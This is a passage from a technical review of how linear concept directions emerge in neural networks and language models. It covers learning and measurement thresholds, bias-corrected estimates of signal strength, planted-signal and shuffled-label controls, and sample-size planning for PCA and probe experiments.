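A model's limited room is one explanation for the effect of frequency. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* analyses next-token prediction when a model has to pass combinations of input features through a layer with few dimensions. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for this task, favours keeping directions that are common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the features are at right angles, a direction's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness, so a feature that is ten times rarer must be ten times as useful to get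 the same priority. In general, the theory picks out a subspace rather than individual named features.

The directions that the theory favours were the most linearly readable in synthetic data, transformers trained for the purpose and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they also worked best for steering.

Concepts that follow a priority order could still appear either suddenly or gradually. If a layer could hold only a fixed number of directions at a given width, widening it would add them one at a time, so each concept would appear at a particular width. If the layer could store many directions imperfectly by letting them overlap, each would become clearer gradually as the layer widened.

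Explanations based on cross-entropy are also incomplete. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that earlier theory explains linear structure in a network's final layer, but experiments consistently find that it is stronger in intermediate layers.

### Smooth growth with exact solutions

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the whole course of learning for a simple linear network. Its input images vary in shape and colour. The shape direction among red images may differ from that among blue images, and the cosine similarity between the two measures how general the network's shape direction is.

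This alignment determines how well a probe transfers. In the two-cloud model's notation, a probe trained on red images classifies blue ones with an accuracy of about Φ(a√ℓ), where a is the alignment. With ℓ = 4, accuracy is 98% if the directions are identical, 84% at an alignment of 0.5, and 50% if they are at right angles. At an alignment of −0.5 it is 16%, the kind of reversal that occurs when researchers apply truth probes to negated statements.

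The solution has no threshold. If v is the suitably scaled variance of a concept in the hidden layer, it grows according to

dv/dt = cv / (1 + v)²

where c depends on how strongly the concept appears in the inputs and in the targets. While v is small, it grows exponentially, so a concept can remain almost invisible for a long time and then rise quickly. Starting from v = 0.001, it takes 4.8 units of time (with c = 1) to reach 0.1 and about as long again to reach 1. After that, growth slows. A researcher with widely spaced checkpoints could mistake this curve for a jump, and using PCA would make it look sharper still.

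Alignment changes differently from variance during training. If the initial weights are very small, the shape directions become almost identical early on, while the concept is still weak. They can stay that way for a long time and then drift apart. The final alignment depends on the data. Let ν be the variance due to the particular combination of shape and colour, divided by the variance due to shape alone. If ν is 0.25 in both inputs and targets, the final alignment is 0.6, however close to 1 it was before. A direction can therefore transfer less well late in training than it did earlier, even with no loss of data or capacity.

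Adding layers changes alignment gradually. If the alignment is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, the formula for deeper networks gives a final alignment of 0.57 with one hidden layer and 0.77 with ten. In image networks, Yang and colleagues confirmed that alignment rises with depth and that smaller initial weights allow a higher peak. They also tested a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, on 18 concepts such as translation from English to Spanish. Removing one nonlinear step just before the layer they measured increased alignment for all 18, but improved probe accuracy by only about 1 percentage point on average. This supports their claim that nonlinearities weaken alignment, but the experiment does not test how directions form over time.

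### A real jump in learning

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found conditions under which a network has a sharp learning threshold. They studied two-layer networks trained on n examples with d-dimensional inputs, where the correct output depends on only a few hidden directions. Some of these directions are easy to learn because the output contains information about which way an input lies along them. Gradient descent begins to learn the easy directions within a few steps at any fixed ratio n/d.

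A direction is hard to learn if the output doesn't depend on its sign, as when the output is the square of the input's position along the direction. The same symmetry delays PCA. In the squared case, a specialised algorithm starts to find the direction at 0.5 examples per dimension. A single artificial neuron trained by gradient descent from a random start is predicted to need about 6.0, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed.

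Above the threshold, the change is also delayed. In a simulation with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss hardly moved. The neuron learned the hidden direction only later, and the gap between its training and test losses then disappeared. Researchers call such late, often abrupt generalisation grokking.

Another spectral threshold explains this. After the first phase of training, the loss is almost flat, so further progress depends on its curvature, which is described by a matrix called the Hessian. With enough data, one eigenvalue of the Hessian separates from the rest. The loss curves downward along the corresponding eigenvector, which partly aligns with the hidden direction, so gradient descent can follow it. Near the threshold, the gap between this eigenvalue and the rest is small, and gradient descent takes longer to escape the flat region. Montanari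 and Wang proved that the curvature changes at this threshold, but the link to what gradient descent eventually learns rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

The threshold also depends on the loss, the activation function and the initial weights. Starting from a specially chosen direction instead of a random one cut the number of examples needed by a factor of five. A better training method could therefore cause a model to gain a direction without any change in its size or data.

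### Outliers in the weights

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar transition in a network's weight matrices. Before training, the matrices are random and their singular values form a bulk. Training adds structured updates, and at some point a singular value leaves the bulk. Lauditi and colleagues call this moment the BBP time.

A sharp BBP time need not mean an abrupt change in what the network does. The structured part of the weights starts to grow with the first update, and at the BBP time it becomes large enough to distinguish from the initial randomness. The BBP time is therefore a detectability threshold, although it involves no sample of activations.

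Lauditi and colleagues also compared networks of different widths using μP, which scales initial weights and learning rates so that wide and narrow networks train alike. With this scaling, the BBP time varied little with width in deep linear networks, and image networks with widths of 256 and 2,048 had similar outliers. Width alone would not make a direction emerge in such networks. However, the description of training as producing a few outliers fits tasks with few possible outputs. In language-model pretraining, where the output can be any token in the vocabulary, training reshaped the whole bulk, so there may be no single moment when a concept's direction separates from the rest.

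### Training time, data and size

The theories differ in the shape of the change and in what drives it:

| Theory | What varies | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Njaradi and colleagues | Pretraining examples per dimension | Overlap of the top component is zero up to a threshold, then rises steeply but continuously |
| *How Does Attention Help?* | Vocabulary, sequences and attention weights | Continuous rise after two barriers |
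| Ravfogel and colleagues | Training time | Long delay, then a rapid rise |
| *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* | Commonness, usefulness and room in the layer | An order of priority; abruptness depends on how features share the room |
| Yang and colleagues | Training time; depth | Smooth rise, sometimes with an overshoot; gradual improvement with depth |
| Montanari and Wang | Training examples per dimension; training time | Jump for hard directions, none for easy ones |
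| Lauditi and colleagues | Training time | Sharp exit from the bulk, with smooth growth underneath |

Most of these changes occur in a network of fixed size, so they do not directly explain differences between finished models. Truth seemed to emerge with scale in three LLaMA-2 models, but all three were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of data cannot explain why their PCA plots differ. A learning threshold could explain the difference only if the larger models needed fewer examples to form a truth direction, as OLMo-7B seems to for factual relations, or had room for a direction that the smaller models did not have room for.

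## How can an experiment tell a change in the model from a limit of measurement?

The most direct test is to vary the number of activations analyzed from one trained model. More activations should reveal a direction hidden by a measurement threshold, and a researcher who has estimated the signal's strength can predict how many are needed. They should not reveal a direction the model never formed, but a failed search is evidence that the direction is absent only if the method would have found a signal of realistic size.

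### Estimating signal strength without the sampling bias

Noise pushes the averages of two classes apart even when the model does not represent the concept. For n balanced activations with equal noise, the squared distance between the averages is typically 4ℓ + 4d/n, where ℓ is the signal strength and d is the hidden size. Suppose a researcher estimated ℓ by dividing the squared distance by four, using 1,000 statements about a concept that no model represents. The estimate would be about 1 at a hidden size of 1,024 and about 8 at 8,192, so the concept would seem to emerge with scale.

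Subtracting the noise term removes the bias:

ℓ̂ = (D² − 4d/n) / 4

Here D is the measured distance in units of the noise standard deviation. If the noise level is unknown, the researcher can use a formula by Bai and Saranadasa, restated in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). For each class, the formula subtracts the total sample variance divided by the number of activations from the squared distance. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) avoids the bias by expanding the squared distance into products of pairs of data points and dropping the product of each point with itself, where the noise accumulates. This method does not require the two classes to have the same covariance.

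With equal noise, the standard error of ℓ̂ is about

√(2d/n² + 4ℓ/n)

Without a signal, only the first term remains, and it gives a standard error of 0.09 for 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions. The second term matters when the signal is strong. In that case, *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) warns that Chen and Qin's power formula may use the wrong standard error.

Unequal noise makes the estimate much less precise. If those activations had the same total variance but a participation ratio of 20, close to Quemy's value for Qwen2.5-7B, the standard error would be 1.3 instead of 0.09. Chen and Qin's p-values are also valid only if the variance isn't dominated by a few directions, but in language models it often is. Recomputing ℓ̂ with shuffled labels gives a null distribution without this assumption.

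Neuroscientists face the same bias when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends computing the difference between two conditions in each of two independent parts of the data, then taking the inner product of the two difference vectors. The noise in the two vectors is unrelated, so it cancels on average. *Representational models* describes a version that first rescales the data by the noise covariance. The result is then closer to what determines a classifier's accuracy, but the rescaling requires a good estimate of that covariance.

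When noise is equal in all directions, Kong and Valiant's estimator adds little, because it also averages products of different data points. It helps when noise is unequal and the sample is too small to estimate the covariance. It then estimates several quantities that weight high-variance directions to different degrees, and combines them to approximate the accuracy of the best linear classifier. It still misses signals in directions with very little variance. To reduce this problem, Kong and Valiant suggest partly equalising the variances with a covariance estimated from a large unlabelled dataset such as Wikipedia. This suits language models well because unlabelled activations are easy to collect.

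### Varying the number of statements

The researcher needs a large pool of distinct statements, because a paraphrase adds less information than a new statement. Part of the pool is used, with its labels, to compute a reference direction. The researcher then draws random subsets of increasing size from the rest, with several at each size, and computes the top principal component and the difference in means for each subset.

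If the limit is one of measurement, PCA should start to find the direction when the number of statements, n, reaches about d/ℓ². The test also works in reverse. In a large model where PCA already finds the direction, removing statements should make PCA stop finding it when n falls to that model's own value of d/ℓ².

Results from models of different sizes should also fall on one curve. In the equal-noise model, PCA's overlap with the true direction starts to rise where ℓ/√γ passes 1, whatever the hidden size. Beyond that point the overlap also depends on γ itself, so the curves for different models separate. Dividing PCA's overlap by that of the difference in means leaves only the factor that creates the BBP threshold. With x = ℓ/√γ, this ratio is

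1 − 1/x²

for x above 1, and zero otherwise. The true direction is unknown, but the researcher can measure both overlaps against the reference direction. Errors in the reference shrink both by the same factor, so they cancel.

If all the models fall on this curve, the measurement threshold explains when PCA finds the concept, though not why ℓ differs between models. If each model follows its own curve, something else also matters, such as competition from stronger features. For real activations, the participation ratio can replace d as a first approximation. But it is a single number and cannot describe the whole spectrum, so a detection limit measured in each model is a better substitute for √γ.

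A similar test has worked for eigenvalues that describe how activations change from layer to layer. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) estimated these eigenvalues in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base while varying the sample size n, and predicted that the error would fall in proportion to 1/√n. Only the Qwen model reached this rate, but the shortfalls in the other cases lay on a single curve when plotted against the sample size that the theory requires in each case.

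*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) comes closest to varying both sample size and model size for a concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using different numbers of spam examples. Larger models often needed fewer examples, especially in the range from one to ten, although the trend was not entirely consistent. If the signal stayed constant, wider models should need more examples, so this result suggests that the signal is stronger in larger models. However, the experiment does not test the BBP threshold because the probes used labels. It also used only one layer per model.

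Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked. This helps distinguish a model that lacks a direction for the concept from one that can't identify the concept at all. A comparison across model sizes should use only the items that every model classifies correctly, so that all the models are tested on the same items.

### Planting a signal of known strength

A researcher can test what a method is able to detect by planting an artificial signal in a model's real activations, where the noise differs between directions. The researcher takes activations from statements unrelated to the concept and splits them at random into two equal groups. To create a concept of strength ℓ, the researcher shifts one group by √ℓ·σ and the other by −√ℓ·σ along a chosen direction, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. The researcher then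 raises ℓ until the method finds the direction in, say, 80% of repeated trials. That value of ℓ is the detection limit for that model and sample size.

A signal of the same strength has far more variance along a noisy direction than along a quiet one, so planted directions should have about as much noise as the estimated concept direction. Recording separately when the signal appears in any component and when it reaches the top two also helps, because a large gap between these limits points to competition from stronger features.

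In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) added noise of known size to text representations and asked how many test examples it took to detect the damage to a probe for verb tense. With GloVe word vectors, 1,024 examples were enough when the noise variance was 0.1, but a variance of 0.03 required up to 16,384.

With fully synthetic data, the experimenter knows the signal completely, but the data are less realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features. Logistic regression with labels identified 4,096 of these features with a mean F1 of 0.974. The best sparse autoencoder, a network that learns features without labels, reached about 0.88. So when a method that doesn't use labels fails to find a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature is missing, even if the method isn't PCA.

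Information known to be present can serve the same purpose as a planted signal. Sion used such positive controls in a later version of his experiment. His probe detected the known information, but it identified which of two unchosen options led onward only 52.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its success on the controls makes it less likely that the probe was too weak, but does not prove that the information about the unchosen options is absent.

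### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between the activations and the concept, so the analysis should then find nothing. Shuffling cannot change PCA's components, but the researcher can test whether the real labels separate along a component more than shuffled labels do.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) combined shuffling with random-matrix theory. They gave sums and products of numbers below 100 to three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia families. For a concept such as the last digit of the answer, they averaged the activations for each digit and found the directions along which the averages differ most. They kept the leading directions along which the averages varied more than in 99% of 1,000 shuffles. Of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept, 89% had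 at least one such direction. Most of the others had too few examples to test, and 20 failed the shuffling test.

The pass rate is this high because the test is weak. Shuffling breaks the link with every property of the problem, so a concept passes if it merely correlates with something the model represents. When Kumar and colleagues also required a well-supported geometric shape, independence from related concepts and an effect on the answer, only 46 of 1,330 cases passed.

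They also compared the largest eigenvalue outside the kept directions with the Marchenko–Pastur edge. For addition, this eigenvalue was on average 6 to 8 times the noise level. They drew no conclusion for multiplication, because they considered the edge a usable reference only when γ is below 0.7. The Marchenko–Pastur law also covers larger values of γ, but it assumes equal noise, which is a more serious problem for real activations. All three models have a hidden size of 4,096, so the study does not test the effect of scale.

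Unequal noise can mislead permutation tests too. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2026) simulated data with one real component and uneven noise. The usual test, which permutes each column separately, selected eleven components. Randomly flipping the sign of each entry instead preserves its size, and therefore the pattern of noise levels, and this test correctly selected one. If a component must be stronger than its counterpart in all 19 sign-flipped copies of the data, the false positive rate is at most 5%. This guarantee requires noise that is symmetric and independent between entries, but background features make the coordinates of activations correlated. A component that passes therefore shows some structure, which may be unrelated to the concept.

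The expected score under the null hypothesis is not always obvious. Sion first planned to use 25% as the baseline for getting both members of a pair right, because that is the rate for two independent guesses. Simulations showed that dependent guesses could reach 50% without any information, so he changed the test before collecting the data.

A probe may also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tests for this with control tasks that give each word an arbitrary label. It measures readability as the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the arbitrary ones. Untrained models provide another baseline, because random weights still pass on information about which words the input contains. If ℓ̂ rises with size in untrained models too, training cannot be the cause.

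### Agreement between halves

If a direction reflects a real difference between the classes, two halves of the data should give similar estimates. In the equal-noise model, the cosine between difference-in-means directions from two separate halves is

r = ℓ / (ℓ + 2γ)

where γ refers to the full sample. Each half is noisier than the whole, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this. Here it gives exactly ℓ/(ℓ + γ), the overlap of the full-sample direction with the true one. A researcher can therefore estimate the overlap without knowing the true direction. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same correction to measure how consistently irrelevant context changes a model's answers to particular questions.

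The two halves must not share any data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from smaller samples with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, the cosine was above 0.9 for most of the 36 datasets. But the smaller samples appear to come from the same 500 pairs, and if so, pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.45. The overlap matters less when the signal is strong. If every pair is equally noisy, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference would correspond to a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction.

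High agreement does not establish what the direction means. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a measurement can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. If both halves of a dataset contain the same confound, the directions estimated from them will agree even if they reflect the confound rather than the concept.

### Giving every model the same number of dimensions

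Random projection can reduce every model's activations to a common dimension k, but it also weakens the signal. With equal noise, a concept of strength ℓ in d dimensions has an average strength of ℓk/d after projection. In the earlier hypothetical family, ℓ rose from 0.5 to 4 as the hidden size rose from 1,024 to 8,192. If the activations were projected to 1,024 dimensions, the average strength would be 0.5 in all four models, so the trend would disappear.

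Random projection thus tests whether the concept's share of the total variance grows, not whether the concept becomes easier to read. Larger hidden sizes alone do not explain a trend that survives projection. But even if the trend disappears, the concept may still be much easier to read in the larger models.

### How much data does a probe need?

A power analysis estimates how often an experiment would detect an effect of a given size. For a probe, this depends on the training set, which determines how good the direction is, and on the test set. Suppose a model has 2,048 dimensions and a concept of strength 0.1. A difference-in-means probe trained on 1,000 statements would be right 52.7% of the time. With another 1,000 statements for testing and a 5% false alarm rate, the researcher would detect the concept only about half the time. Using all 2,000 statements to compute ℓ̂ would raise the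 detection rate to about 90%, because that estimate does not require a good direction.

Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot study and collecting enough data for statistical power of at least 80%. To compare two probes on the same test examples, they use McNemar's test, which counts the examples that only one of the probes gets right. They estimate power by repeatedly drawing test sets from the available data. For verb tense, 1,024 test examples were too few to distinguish the language model BERT from GloVe, but 4,096 were enough.

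They also propose a formula for the required training data, but it is unreliable. For that comparison, its estimates ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot, when about 16,000 were enough. The formula also miscounts the possible probes. It assumes 2³² × (d + 1), but d + 1 weights with 2³² values each allow (2³²)^(d+1). With the correct count, the formula would guarantee only an accuracy error below 1.67 at 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 examples, which is meaningless because the error cannot exceed 1. The simulations do not depend on this formula.

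Zhu and colleagues call a comparison "collapsed" when there is no difference for more data to reveal. They give the example of logistic regression and a small neural network detecting swapped words in BERT, which even 16,384 test examples did not separate. The same problem arises with a missing concept direction, since a finite experiment can only put an upper limit on ℓ and cannot show that it is exactly zero.

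### What transfer and intervention add

Transfer tests whether a direction generalises beyond the dataset that produced it, but an improvement in transfer does not show when the direction first appeared. Two dataset-specific directions can exist long before they align, as the directions for city statements and their negations do across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Transfer can also fail because one of the datasets has a confound, even when the model has a general direction.

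Interventions test whether changing a direction affects the output, but the effect also depends on what later layers do with the information. Kumar and colleagues could read most arithmetic concepts in all three models, but removing the directions lowered accuracy by 18.1 percentage points in Pythia, 15.4 in GPT-J and only 5.0 in Llama. A direction could therefore exist well before an intervention has a large effect. An intervention could also work through a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate, so an effect does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

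Different measures can place a concept's appearance at different points in the same training run. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracks how sensitive the prediction loss is to changes along a concept's directions, compared with random directions and a control task. The first peak in this measure came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. But the concept may already have been readable before the probe's score rose fastest.

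### Why is a direction missing?

If ℓ̂ stays near zero as the sample grows, and the method finds planted signals, the researcher can rule out that a measurement threshold caused the method to miss a signal above the upper limit. The researcher cannot tell from the activations of one finished model whether the signal is weak or absent because of the model's size or because of a learning threshold.

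Training the same small model for longer, or on more text about the concept, can test for a learning threshold. If the direction then forms, the original model had enough capacity but not enough training. If it does not form, limited capacity becomes a more likely explanation, although a different random seed or training method might still produce the direction.

When the training data are public, an easier test is to group facts by how often they appear in the data and estimate ℓ separately for each group. If the signal depends on a threshold in the amount of data, it should appear for common facts and not for rare ones within the same model. The groups should contain equal numbers of facts that the model answers correctly, since frequency also affects the model's accuracy.

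### A worked example

Suppose a PCA plot of 1,000 statements separates true from false ones in a large model with a hidden size of 4,096, but not in a small model with a hidden size of 2,048. All the numbers below are theoretical and assume equal noise.

In the small model, the squared distance between the class averages is 11.4. The noise term is 4 × 2,048/1,000 = 8.2, so ℓ̂ = (11.4 − 8.2)/4 = 0.8. Without a signal, the standard error of ℓ̂ would be 0.064. The estimate is about 12.5 standard errors above zero, so the original 1,000 statements are already enough to show that the classes differ. PCA misses this difference because 0.8 is below the BBP threshold of 1.43.

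PCA should begin to find the direction at about 2,048/0.8² = 3,200 statements. Given the uncertainty in ℓ̂, the transition should come between about 2,200 and 5,200 statements. The researcher therefore collects 10,000 statements and repeats the analysis on subsets. The middle columns show the expected results if ℓ is 0.8. If the direction is absent, both accuracies stay at 50%, and ℓ̂ stays near zero with the standard error in the last column.

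| Statements | PCA overlap | PCA accuracy | Accuracy with labels | Standard error of ℓ̂ if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 68% | 0.064 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 50% | 72% | 0.032 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 62% | 76% | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 74% | 79% | 0.006 |

In the large model, ℓ̂ is 4, so PCA should stop detecting the direction when the researcher uses fewer than about 256 statements. With 320 statements, the ratio of PCA's overlap to that of the difference in means should be 0.2, the same as in the small model with 4,000 statements. If both predictions hold, the measurement threshold explains the difference between the original plots, although the signal is still five times as strong in the large model.

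Planted signals might instead show that a concept is detectable but too weak to appear in a plot of the top two principal components. Suppose that, with 1,000 statements, PCA finds planted signals in its lower components at a strength of 0.3, but in the top two only at a strength of 20. A concept of strength 0.8 should then already be visible in a lower component, and more statements would not bring it into the plot.

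If ℓ̂ had instead been zero, the strength of the conclusion would depend on the sample size. With 1,000 statements, the 95% upper limit on ℓ is about 0.1, which still allows a direction that classifies 63% of statements correctly. With 10,000 statements, the limit is about 0.01, and the best possible accuracy falls to 54%.

The next table covers the main patterns a researcher might find in the small model. Some of them fit more than one explanation.

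| Result in the small model | Most likely reading | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ̂ is above zero, and PCA finds the direction near the predicted sample size | Measurement threshold | Why the signal is weaker than in the large model |
| ℓ̂ is above the detection limit, but the concept appears only in lower components | The direction exists, but other features vary more | Whether the ranking affects how the model uses the concept |
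| ℓ̂ stays near zero, planted signals are visible, and more training produces the direction | Learning threshold | Whether the amount of data, its content or training time matters most |
| ℓ̂ stays near zero, planted signals are visible, and more training does not help | No direction at this size | Whether another seed or training method would produce one |
| ℓ̂ is near zero, but the method also misses planted signals of realistic strength | Ambiguous | All three readings remain possible |
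| ℓ̂ is above zero, but equally large in an untrained model | The signal probably comes from the words | Whether a weaker concept signal is also present |
| The probe works on one dataset and reverses on another | The probe found a different feature | Whether a general direction also exists |
| ℓ̂ jumps between two neighbouring model sizes, well above the detection limit in the larger one | A real difference between the models | Whether size, training data or the random seed caused it |
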